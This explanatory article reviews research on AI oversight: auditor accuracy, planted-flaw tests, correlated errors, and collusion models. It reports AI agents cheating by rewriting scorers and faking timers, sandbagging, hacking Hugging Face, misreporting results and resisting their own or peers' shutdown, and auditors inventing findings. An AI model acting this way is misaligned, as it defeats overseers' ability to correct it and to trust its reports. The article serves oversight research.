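Other industries already use such tests. The US Transportation Security Administration inserts images of fictitious weapons into airport X-ray scans and records how often screeners notice them. US medical laboratories must analyse test samples alongside those of real patients or face sanctions. Only the assessors know the correct results in advance.

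AI companies have started to test the AI layer in this way. After its pilot on auto mode, Apollo ran a similar test of OpenAI's equivalent reviewer. No company has published a comparable test of the people who handle the flags. Anthropic acknowledges that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review or of the AI summaries the reviewers read. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

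The proposed measure needs some refinement. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws and its monitors flag 90. AI filters then discard 40 of the flags, human reviewers dismiss another ten as harmless, and nobody finds the ten flaws that the monitors missed. The miss rate is 10% if a flag counts as finding the flaw, but 60 of the 100 flaws are still in place. Publishing the results for each stage would reveal this.

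The tests probably make detection look better than it is, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. The tests also cover only the kinds of flaw the testers thought to plant.

A flag is of little use if people respond too late, so Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report the total time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy. In an incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A surge of flags could cause much longer delays. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks to clear. A company would presumably assign more reviewers in an emergency, but how many it could find at short notice is unknown.

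Companies would list the major decisions they reserve for people and report any that an AI agent made anyway. Anthropic is considering such a list but has not said what would be on it. Companies would also plant flawed proposals and count how many the responsible people reject. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. Some of them would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the figure overstates the agents' influence, but it suggests that a person's approval of a decision is weak evidence that they used their own judgement.

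### Could each layer weaken the others?

In any layered arrangement, each layer may relax because the others exist. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about proposals to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He warned that adding guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

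One risk of adding safeguards is common-mode error, in which a single fault defeats all of them. A second aircraft engine protects against the failure of the first, but each extra engine could also catch fire and bring down the aircraft, just as each extra guard might be working for terrorists. An additional AI monitor with access to all of a company's systems is another program that an attacker could take over, and it may make the same errors as the agents it watches.

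Another risk is shirking, where people put in less effort because they expect someone else to catch the problem. The design specialist Don Norman suspects that this contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), he notes that more than 100 people had reviewed the craft, yet its switches were apparently installed upside down. An AI company's reviewers may trust the monitors to have found anything serious, and regulators may trust the reviewers.

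Finally, people may take greater risks when they feel safer, as when drivers with seat belts go faster. A company might give its agents wider permissions because a monitor is watching them. Norman adds that dedicated workers get around safeguards that interfere with their work, for example by propping open locked doors. Many Claude Code users similarly bypass permission checks.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, the nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn (2004) replied that Sagan had given a warning, not a proof, because the outcome depends on how strong effects such as shirking are. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards' failures are otherwise independent, two guards are 84% effective together, three are 83% effective and six are useless. Bunn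 supposed instead that each additional guard makes the others only 5% less effective than they were, in which case three guards are about 97% effective together.

No public data showed which assumption was closer to the truth. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported part of Sagan's argument with a simulation. As managers hired more guards, security improved, then fell before reaching the level they wanted because the number of infiltrators grew. Shirking made the decline worse. Overcompensation did not cause a decline by itself, but it made the site more vulnerable to infiltration. Ghaffarzadegan explains that the result depended on assuming that managers' capacity to supervise guards stayed fixed as the force grew. AI companies may be in a similar position if they add monitors much faster than they add people to check them.

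Bunn also pointed out that a larger force can organise itself better, for example by requiring two people to be present for any critical task so that one traitor can't act alone. The layers in the divided arrangement also differ more than Sagan's guards, because they do different jobs. A regulator who audits the planted-flaw tests is looking for different problems from the monitor. But this helps only if the regulator checks the results and doesn't assume that the company has.

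To address this uncertainty, Bunn proposed testing the guards with mock attacks. He wanted independent teams to design the exercises because guards are unlikely to seriously consider that they might be shirking. Planting flaws for reviewers to find would test AI oversight in the same way, provided that someone other than the reviewers' own managers plants them. The results would reflect any shirking that persists during the test, so nobody would have to estimate it from theory.

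### Who chooses the cases that people see?

People who see only escalated cases depend on AI systems to choose those cases. A monitor won't escalate a danger it fails to recognise, and one that colludes with an agent can withhold the worst cases. Reviewers might then judge every case they receive correctly and still give the company false confidence. People also depend on the agent itself, which often decides when to ask for help. Anthropic found that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often.

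This is why the divided arrangement has people sample the unescalated cases too. A random sample doesn't depend on a monitor's judgement, but it is poor at finding rare failures. If reviewers read 300 transcripts chosen at random and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% contain a problem they would recognise. At Anthropic's volume, 1% could still be 500,000 transcripts a week. The 50 or so transcripts that Anthropic's reviewers read each week are ones the monitors flagged, so reviewers can't use them to learn about the ones the monitors didn't flag.

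A company can improve its odds of catching serious problems by sampling more heavily where an error would do the most harm, such as in changes to the monitoring software itself. It can also have a differently built AI system choose some of the cases, which helps if the two systems miss different problems. Planting flaws is a more efficient way to measure how often monitors miss known problems, because testers don't have to wait for a rare failure. Random samples remain useful for finding problems nobody thought to plant.

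Reviewers who rarely see ordinary work also have little to compare a suspicious case with, which adds to the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. Like others who want people to practise without AI, Tomašev and colleagues suggest deliberately giving people some tasks that AI could do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*. That would slow the work, so competition would threaten this safeguard too.

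## How accurately do AI systems judge other AI systems?

Even when people and institutions share the work, AI systems review almost everything first, so their accuracy matters a great deal. Researchers can measure it only on cases where they already know the right answer. Anthropic has one such set, but it contains only 52 real cases of overreach, each concerning a single command. METR's *MALT* (2025) is much larger and contains complete runs, in which an agent works on a task from beginning to end.

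### METR's labelled transcripts

The collection holds 10,919 transcripts of agents attempting software and research tasks, using 21 models. METR had begun to rely on AI monitors in its own evaluations and had no way to check that they worked. Its staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts. They judged 1,014 harmless and found behaviour in the other 1,676 that could distort an evaluation. METR presumes that the remaining transcripts are harmless but expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, so it scored its monitors only on the reviewed transcripts.

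Most of the testing concerns two kinds of misconduct, cheating and sandbagging. An agent cheats when it gets round the rules of its task, which is another form of reward hacking. It sandbags when it deliberately does worse than it could, perhaps to hide a dangerous ability.

The collection includes 103 runs in which METR found agents cheating without being told to. Staff looked for unusual scores, searched for words such as "hack", had AI systems screen some transcripts, and then reviewed each case by hand. This method probably favours cheating that is easy to notice. If a cheat fooled both the searches and the reviewers, its transcript would be labelled harmless, and a monitor that spotted it would be penalised for a false alarm.

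The underperformance is mostly staged. METR searched its existing runs for sabotage and found none, so staff told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to do badly without getting caught. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have made the sabotage trivial to detect, so a second model edited the reasoning to change "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". The edited sentence still makes the sabotage easy to detect, and a model that was really trying to hide its abilities might never write it.

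Each monitor read a transcript in chunks and gave it a score from 0 to 10 for the suspected behaviour, with a reason. The best monitors scored a cheating run higher than a harmless one in about 96% of pairs, and a sandbagging run higher in about 91%. A run is flagged if its score reaches a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more misconduct but raises more false alarms. METR chose a false-alarm rate of 5%, or about 51 of the 1,014 harmless runs, because its staff had time to review roughly that share during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the cheating runs and 78% of the sandbagging runs.

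METR gave every model the same instructions and did not refine them, so a company that put more effort into its monitors might do better. But it might also face agents that hide their misconduct more skilfully than these did.

### What the auditors caught and missed

In October 2026, Hall and Thompson reran the test with two of METR's original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the cheating and around 80% of the underperformance. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* gives the figures as 98% for cheating and between 71% and 81% for underperformance.

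OpenTools attributes the 98% to GPT-5, which was also METR's best monitor a year earlier, at 87%, so a newer model can't explain the improvement. Hall and Thompson also kept their instructions close to METR's, so some smaller difference in the set-up or the choice of transcripts may account for it. The collection has only 103 cheating runs, so each one changes the catch rate by about a percentage point. A company's own monitors may therefore not match a published catch rate.

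Every auditor caught one agent, which was running OpenAI's o3 model. Its task was to build a system for solving programming-contest problems, but it noticed that it shared a software library with its grading program and changed the scoring function so that every answer passed. It wrote in its chain of thought that the scorer would now "believe every submission is correct".

The auditors missed some trickier cases, and OpenTools also reports that subtle cheating went undetected. But METR's earlier test shows that a monitor can miss blatant cheating too. An agent that was supposed to make a program run faster instead altered the computer's clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had improved the program without "mocking timers", although the agent had done exactly that.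 Anyone relying on this explanation would have thought the monitor had checked the clock and found nothing wrong.

METR thinks better instructions and more capable monitors would prevent many failures like this one. It is less hopeful about deliberate underperformance. When the researchers hid the agents' reasoning from the monitors, detection of cheating hardly changed, because an agent that cheats usually has to put the cheat in its code. Detection of underperformance got worse, because some of it shows up only in the reasoning. Rewriting the reasoning to be vague, terse or a mixture of languages had little effect on detection.

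A skilled sandbagger might produce the same work as a weaker model, leaving no evidence in its transcript. To catch it, an auditor would have to compare many runs and notice, for instance, that the model does well at chemistry but strangely badly at one dangerous branch of it. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, similarly criticizes judges that read one transcript at a time for missing failures visible only across several. The figure of about 80% therefore applies to underperformance that a single transcript can reveal. METR advises against relying on transcripts to catch the rest.

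Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect they could have got the models to comply by rewording the request, but they kept the wording close to METR's so that the results would be comparable. Refusals don't count toward the miss rate or the false-alarm rate. A newer model might refuse to do an audit that an older one accepted, so a company should test for this before it switches auditors.

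### When misconduct is rare

A false-alarm rate of 5% suited METR, which had a limited number of runs to review. A company with millions of runs would have many more flags to review, and if misconduct were rare, most of them would be wrong, as with auto mode's blocked commands. For example, if its agents completed a million runs and almost all were harmless, an auditor that caught 98% of the bad runs and flagged 5% of the harmless ones would raise nearly 50,000 false alarms.

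| Bad runs per million | Bad runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 980 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 20,000 | 19,600 | 49,000 | 29% |
| 100,000 | 98,000 | 45,000 | 69% |

With 1,000 bad runs, a reviewer would open about 51 harmless transcripts for every bad one. At five minutes each, the 50,930 flagged transcripts would take one person about two years of full-time work, and few reviewers would still be reading carefully by the end.

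OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At the error rates in the table, that ratio would arise if about one run in thirty were bad. METR's reviewed transcripts contain more bad runs than harmless ones, so nearly all of an auditor's flags there would be right. In ordinary use, where bad runs are rarer, a much larger share of the same auditor's flags would be wrong.

A second stage can shrink the pile. In Anthropic's auto mode, the slower check removed about 95% of the first filter's false alarms, but it also released about 11% of the dangerous commands the filter had caught. Applying those proportions to the case with 1,000 bad runs gives these results:

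| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Bad runs flagged | 980 | 871 |
| Bad runs missed | 20 | 129 |
| Harmless runs flagged | 49,950 | 2,351 |
| Share of flags that are right | 2% | 27% |
| Time for one reviewer | About two years | About seven weeks |

Adding the second stage makes human review practical, but more than six times as many bad runs go undetected. The exact numbers are only illustrative, because Anthropic measured its rates on single commands rather than whole runs. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the harm. A company might accept missing 129 cases of an agent overstating its progress, but not that many attempts to sabotage its security.

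Raising a single auditor's threshold takes fewer resources than adding a second stage, but it may have little effect. METR found that monitors rarely gave scores other than 0 or 10. If the auditor scores runs the same way, moving its threshold from 4 to 6 would change almost no verdicts.

Developers can also train a model for auditing. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to question other models that had hidden behaviours planted in their instructions. Under the first two reward schemes, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. The researchers then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and devoted half of the training to models with no hidden behaviours. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger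 Claude Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99%.

This is encouraging because it shows that developers can teach an auditor to recognize innocent models as well as guilty ones. But the auditor questioned models in staged conversations, which is a different task from reading transcripts of agents at work. Rosu and Wang also cite earlier research in which auditing systems already in use largely failed on models that developers had hardened against them.

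### Counting misconduct instead of catching it

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested don't seem a feasible way to catch nearly every bad run, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. An auditor can be wrong about many individual runs and still support a good estimate, provided that someone knows how often it errs. If it flags a share q of all runs, catches a share c of the bad ones and flags a share f of the harmless ones, then the true share of bad runs is

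p = (q − f) / (c − f).

In the first row of the table, the auditor flags 5.093% of all runs. With c at 98% and f at 5%, the formula gives 0.1%, the correct rate, even though 98% of the flags are wrong.

When misconduct is this rare, the false-alarm rate f has to be known very precisely. If the company thought the rate was 4.9% instead of 5%, its estimate would double, and at 5.1% the formula would give a negative number of bad runs. A test on 1,014 harmless runs is too imprecise, because it measures a 5% rate only to within about 1.3 percentage points either way. Hall and Thompson's conclusion is therefore more reliable for misconduct that affects one run in ten than for misconduct that affects one in a thousand.

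For rare misconduct, people can check a random sample of the flags instead of reading them all. If they read 1,000 of the 50,930, they should find about 19 real cases, from which they could estimate that the auditor had caught roughly 600 to 1,500 bad runs. This would take about two weeks of reading instead of two years. The estimate excludes bad runs the auditor missed, so the company would still need planted flaws or a sample of unflagged runs to estimate the total.

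Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, applied AI judges to 8,600 real programming sessions. Some came from a public collection and the rest from Transluce, Zhang's employer, which makes tools for analysing agents. The judges looked for agents that oversold their success or weakened the checks on their work. One agent deleted a test it couldn't convert, then announced that it had converted the set.

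| | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe evasion of checks | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The researchers took particular care to avoid false alarms in severe cases. While refining the judges' instructions, they had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue that each severe flag was mistaken and then decide whether to overturn it. People reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that the final judge was Claude Opus 5, one of the models that refused to work for Hall and Thompson. This supports their suspicion that the wording of the request caused the refusal.

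The judge flagged practically none of Transluce's own sessions for severe evasion. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions, it would have flagged about 37 of them, so its false-alarm rate on those sessions must have been far below 1%. At a 1% rate, about half of the cases in the public collection would be mistakes. The public sessions may have been harder to judge, so the low rate on Transluce's sessions doesn't prove that the 1.9% estimate is right, but it does make the estimate more credible.

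### AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

Investigating an incident is harder than auditing for one known kind of misconduct, because the investigator has to work out what happened and why. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used AI to study the incident, and describe how in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

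The three investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days between late July and mid-August. OpenAI's terms allowed it to redact non-public information. The investigators worked from about 285 transcripts on the first two visits and received a much broader set on the third, for a total of roughly 1,300. They substantially expanded and revised their report after each return visit, so their earlier accounts had depended heavily on which transcripts they had seen.

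The AI analysts that did most of the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and often directed layers of other agents. They looked for patterns and selected a small number of passages for people to inspect. OpenAI donated the $400,000 of computing credits, around $300 per transcript, and eventually let the analysts process 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the original limit.

OpenAI also had to switch off filters that stop the model from helping with hacking, because they interfered with the analysis. The investigators call this change crucial. As with the refusals in Hall and Thompson's test, safeguards against misconduct can get in the way of investigating it. Without the developer's cooperation, an outside body might not have been able to use the model for this work.

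The investigators struggled to check the analysts' findings by hand. A passage from a transcript seldom made sense without a lot of surrounding material. The analysts also wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators had to take much of it on trust. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Greenblatt "semi-jokingly" called the work a "slop-vestigation", after "slop", slang for poor-quality AI output.

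Wijk and colleagues give three reasons why this dependence limits their conclusions. The most straightforward is that errors may go unnoticed. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. This may also have biased the investigators' impressions, since they could not read every transcript closely enough to correct for it. They worry that their report is too charitable about the agents' deceptions or exaggerates how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. In one case, an analyst described a plainly malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. A second analyst then suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents had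 approved the act. Albergotti compares this to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because his fellow robbers approved the job.

That example shows a risk of using a second stage to remove false alarms. A sceptical second reader helps if it has good reasons to dismiss a flag. Here the second analyst made a poor account worse, and a person who saw only its conclusion would have been less likely to investigate.

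Finally, the analysts might have lied. GPT-5.6 Sol had knowingly cooperated with other agents in forbidden activity, and the investigators feared that reading about such cooperation could encourage it to side with the agents it was studying. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident they would have detected one.

They had more success in checking whether their evidence was complete. They drew 100 of the agents' messages at random, searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A modest sample was enough because the question had a definite answer for each message, which judgments about an agent's motives lack. An AI analyst's counts may therefore deserve more trust than its explanations of motives, provided that people can test a sample of the counts.

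Albergotti sees the investigation as a real-world test of using AI against AI, and says the idea "came up short". The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors and written more useful reports. But they say a similar investigation in the time they had would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. They are less confident in their findings than they would be about a simpler incident that people could examine by hand.

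The investigation is weaker evidence about accuracy than the tests on METR's transcripts, because nobody has a correct account of the incident to compare with the analysts' version. The known errors are only the ones that people happened to catch. Future investigators could measure accuracy better by planting a few invented transcripts among the real ones.

Accuracy may also be harder to maintain with newer agents. Taylor and colleagues reported in December 2026 that some of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening faster than they had expected.

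## Do AI overseers fail together with the systems they watch?

If two AI auditors each miss 10% of bad runs and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of bad runs should get past both. If they miss the same runs, the second auditor adds no protection. Overseers can share a blind spot with each other or with the agent they watch. An overseer might also notice misconduct and let it pass.

### What a second overseer adds

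Suppose one overseer misses a share m1 of harmful actions and another misses a share m2. The share that both miss is

m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2)),

where r is the correlation between their misses. The first term is how often unrelated misses would coincide by chance. The second adds the coincidences that arise because both overseers find the same cases hard. If each misses 10%, the results are:

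| Correlation r | Share that both miss | Of the actions the first misses, share the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

The last column shows why an overseer's own miss rate is a poor guide to how much it adds. At a correlation of 0.5, a second overseer that catches 90% of all harmful actions catches only 45% of those the first one missed.

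A less accurate overseer can therefore be the better addition. If the second overseer misses 20% of harmful actions but its misses have a correlation of only 0.1 with the first's, the two together miss 3.2%, compared with 5.5% for the more accurate but more similar pair.

The same reasoning applies to an agent and its reviewer. If an agent mistakes "clean up old branches" for permission to delete shared work, a reviewer built on a similar model may be unusually likely to make the same mistake.

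### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. Of these, 71 had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions for HELM, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. When two of these models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On a larger leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

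Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. The percentages measure how often two models that both err give the same wrong answer, so they are not values of r, which measures how often the models err on the same cases.

The percentages do matter when a judge has no answer key, because it tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or model family. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

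Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone. The measure, called CAPA, subtracts such chance agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

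A CAPA score of 0 means two models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

The researchers then had nine AI judges mark written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, which explains some of this correlation. But when the researchers held accuracy constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the test (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

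Both studies found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues found this among 130 models, even when comparing each model only with those from other developers. If the trend continues, overseers will become less independent as they become more accurate. However, the evidence comes mainly from exam questions and models that are now old. Goel and colleagues also found that similarity correlates with judges' marks, but did not establish that one causes the other.

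Newer studies also find shared errors in law and forecasting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of AI forecasters and estimated that consulting three of them was equivalent to consulting about 1.3 independent forecasters.

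Oversight could let any single overseer block an action instead of requiring a majority vote. Drexler's design relies on a lone critic in this way. For 98.4% of the legal questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, so this rule could use correct answers that a majority would outvote. It would also raise more false alarms. If 15 overseers each wrongly objected to 1% of harmless actions, and their errors were unrelated, they would together block 14% of harmless actions, and someone would have to work out which objections were right.

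### Do models go easy on their own work?

An overseer that shares an agent's blind spots might also favour the agent's work because it recognises the work as its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the safety or correctness of actions such as changes to a program. Models tended to rate an action more favourably when they had just taken it in the same conversation than when they saw it in a new one. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve insecure code.

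The bias also made ratings less informative, because it raised scores more for bad work than for good work. In a new conversation, a model rated working code above faulty code in about 99% of pairs. When it rated its code in the same response that produced it, the figure fell to 89%.

Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself cause the bias, and the bias was weak or absent when another model had taken the action. A developer can therefore avoid much of the problem by having a separate copy review the work in a new conversation. Claude Code's auto mode already separates acting from reviewing. But a developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on prepared examples will overestimate how well it reviews its own work, because the agent did not produce those examples.

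Earlier studies had reported a broader bias, in which AI judges prefer their own answers to those of other models. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran four of those studies with an extra control. When a judge had preferred its own bad answer to a better one, they replaced the bad answer with an equally bad one from a different model. The judge often preferred that answer too. On average, such confusion on hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and half of the reported biases were no longer statistically significant. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likewise found that a judge gained nothing from reading text written by its own model.

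Most of what looked like favouritism was therefore ordinary error. This is only partly reassuring, because a judge that cannot solve a problem may approve a bad solution no matter who wrote it. The finding also suggests that hiding the author's identity from a judge will achieve little.

A checker built on the same model as the agent can still be useful if it works differently. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes several ways to do this. The checker can compare several attempts at a task and investigate where they conflict, or it can focus on one claim and look up its source. People can also give it a list of past failures to check for. All of these make the checker's errors less correlated with the agent's.

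### When the overseer's verdict could shut down another AI

The overseer failures described so far were unintentional. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues, tested whether an overseer would deliberately protect another AI system. The eight models tested were OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7.

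Each model worked as an agent in a fictional company. In some scenarios it graded a second agent, called its peer, whose work was bad enough to fail. In others it managed files on a server that held the peer. In both, the company would shut the peer down if the model did its job as instructed, and nobody asked the model to prevent this. A company file or the model's own stored memory described how well the two had worked together, summarised as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

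All eight models sometimes misreported results or interfered with the shutdown, at rates that varied widely by model and scenario. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials of one scenario. The models also protected uncooperative peers, though less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly, refusing the task and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal. An operator can deal with an open refusal more easily than with a false report, because the operator knows that the check has not taken place.

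Models also protected themselves more when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials with a peer and 1% without one. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 three shutdown decisions: one about the model itself with no peer mentioned, one about itself with a peer mentioned, and one about the peer. Mentioning a peer raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. Some models also protected the peer. Across the experiment, models resisted covertly, refused on principle or complied fully.

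An independent replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed in five models that protection occurs and generally increases with trust. However, Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points, and when Potter's team reran that model with the same set-up, its results had changed too. An unannounced update to the model may have been the cause.

The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. The four models tested protected the employee about as much as they had protected the AI system. This is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems. The models may instead have learned to avoid harming any colleague, or to act out a familiar kind of story. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the research centre behind the original experiments, describes "peer-preservation"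 as a label for the behaviour that does not imply consciousness or genuine intent.

### Are the scenarios too contrived?

The experimenters set things up so that honest work ended in a shutdown, and they gave the overseer a history with the agent it was judging. Few real reviewers are in that position. Similar experiments have also been questioned before. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind re-examined earlier experiments in which models schemed to save themselves, and found that the scheming almost disappeared when its researchers removed language stressing the importance of the model's goal.

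Song replied that her team's instructions contained no such language. The team also ran one scenario in software that companies use to build agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently protected its peer. The behaviour therefore didn't depend on the researchers' own software, though the scenario was still invented.

The Hugging Face hack is better evidence that AI systems can side with one another outside staged tests. During the hack, OpenAI's agents helped one another without authorisation, and the AI analysts that later studied them tended to adopt the agents' viewpoint. But the agents were working together on a task rather than overseeing one another, and the analysts may simply have been influenced by what they read.

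The experiments therefore show that an overseer can take an agent's side without a bribe, an instruction or a prior agreement, but they are a poor guide to how often deployed overseers would do so. Auto mode's reviewer judges a single command, and if it refuses, the agent only has to look for another way. An AI system that recommends which agents a company should retire, after working with them for months, would be much closer to the experiments.

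Such a company could have another monitor read the overseer's reasoning. In the replication, Kimi K2.5 both acknowledged that it was going against its instructions and gave a justification in 99% of the transcripts in which it misbehaved. This protection lasts only while models write down such acknowledgements and justifications.

### Tirole's model of a bribed supervisor

Economists have spent decades studying collusion between human supervisors and the people they watch. The best-known model, which Jean Tirole published in 1986, has a principal, a supervisor and an agent. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985), an earlier working paper, gives the example of a factory. The agent is a worker whose output may be faulty, and the supervisor is an engineer who inspects a sample of it. The principal, who owns the factory, sees only that the goods were delivered and relies on the engineer's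 report.

If the worker can't offer the engineer anything, a fixed salary is enough, because the engineer has no reason to lie. Trouble starts when the worker can return a favour that the owner can't see. Suppose a bad report would cost the worker $100. The worker would give up to $100 for silence, but favours are often worth less to the person who receives them than they cost. If $100 worth of favours is worth only $60 to the engineer, the owner can prevent collusion by paying the engineer more than $60 for each proven fault. In general, the condition is

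R > k·L,

where R is the supervisor's reward for reporting, L is what the agent would lose, and k is the fraction of the agent's offer that reaches the supervisor as a benefit.

The owner can satisfy the condition by raising R, lowering k by making favours harder to exchange, or reducing the penalty L, though a lower penalty also gives the worker less reason to work carefully. If the owner does none of these, the engineer may be useless. In Tirole's example, the engineer and worker always gain by reporting few faults and sharing the benefit, so the owner would do better not to hire an engineer.

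Supervisors can collude with the people they oversee without being bribed. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of the French state tobacco monopoly, where foremen usually sided with their workers and told management little. He expects organisations to respond by keeping relationships between supervisors and agents short, bringing in outsiders, limiting rewards, and replacing personal judgement with impersonal rules.

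### Which of Tirole's remedies suit AI?

Paying for reports is the hardest remedy to transfer to AI overseers. They have no salary, so the nearest equivalent is to reward them during training for reporting misconduct. But this is safe only if the overseer can't invent faults, and the auditor that Rosu and Wang trained learned to invent them under their early reward schemes.

Peer-preservation creates another difficulty, because the peers in those experiments offered no bribe for a reward to outbid. In the model, the reward would have to exceed any offer plus the weight the overseer already gives to the agent's survival. That weight appears to differ greatly between AI systems, and it may change when a developer updates one.

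Short relationships are much easier to arrange with AI. A factory has to move staff around, but an AI company can begin every review with a copy of the overseer that has no memory of the agent. The experiments suggest that this would help, since models protected trusted peers the most. It would not fully solve the problem, because they also protected peers they had reason to distrust. Berkeley RDI warns that models with lasting memories could form stronger attachments. A company can also avoid telling the overseer what will happen to an agent that fails.

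Restricting what the agent can send to the overseer makes favours and persuasion harder, and auto mode does this by removing the agent's explanations. Fixed rules go further because they leave no discretion to abuse. For example, a program can reject any payment to an account number missing from the company's records. But no simple rule would determine what a user meant by "old branches".

### Would overseers from different developers help?

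Bringing in an outsider would mean using one developer's model to check another's. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, provide the broadest test of this idea, with 37 models and nine sets of problems in subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge. One model solved a problem and another accepted or rejected the solution. The researchers measured the checker's value as

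gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct.

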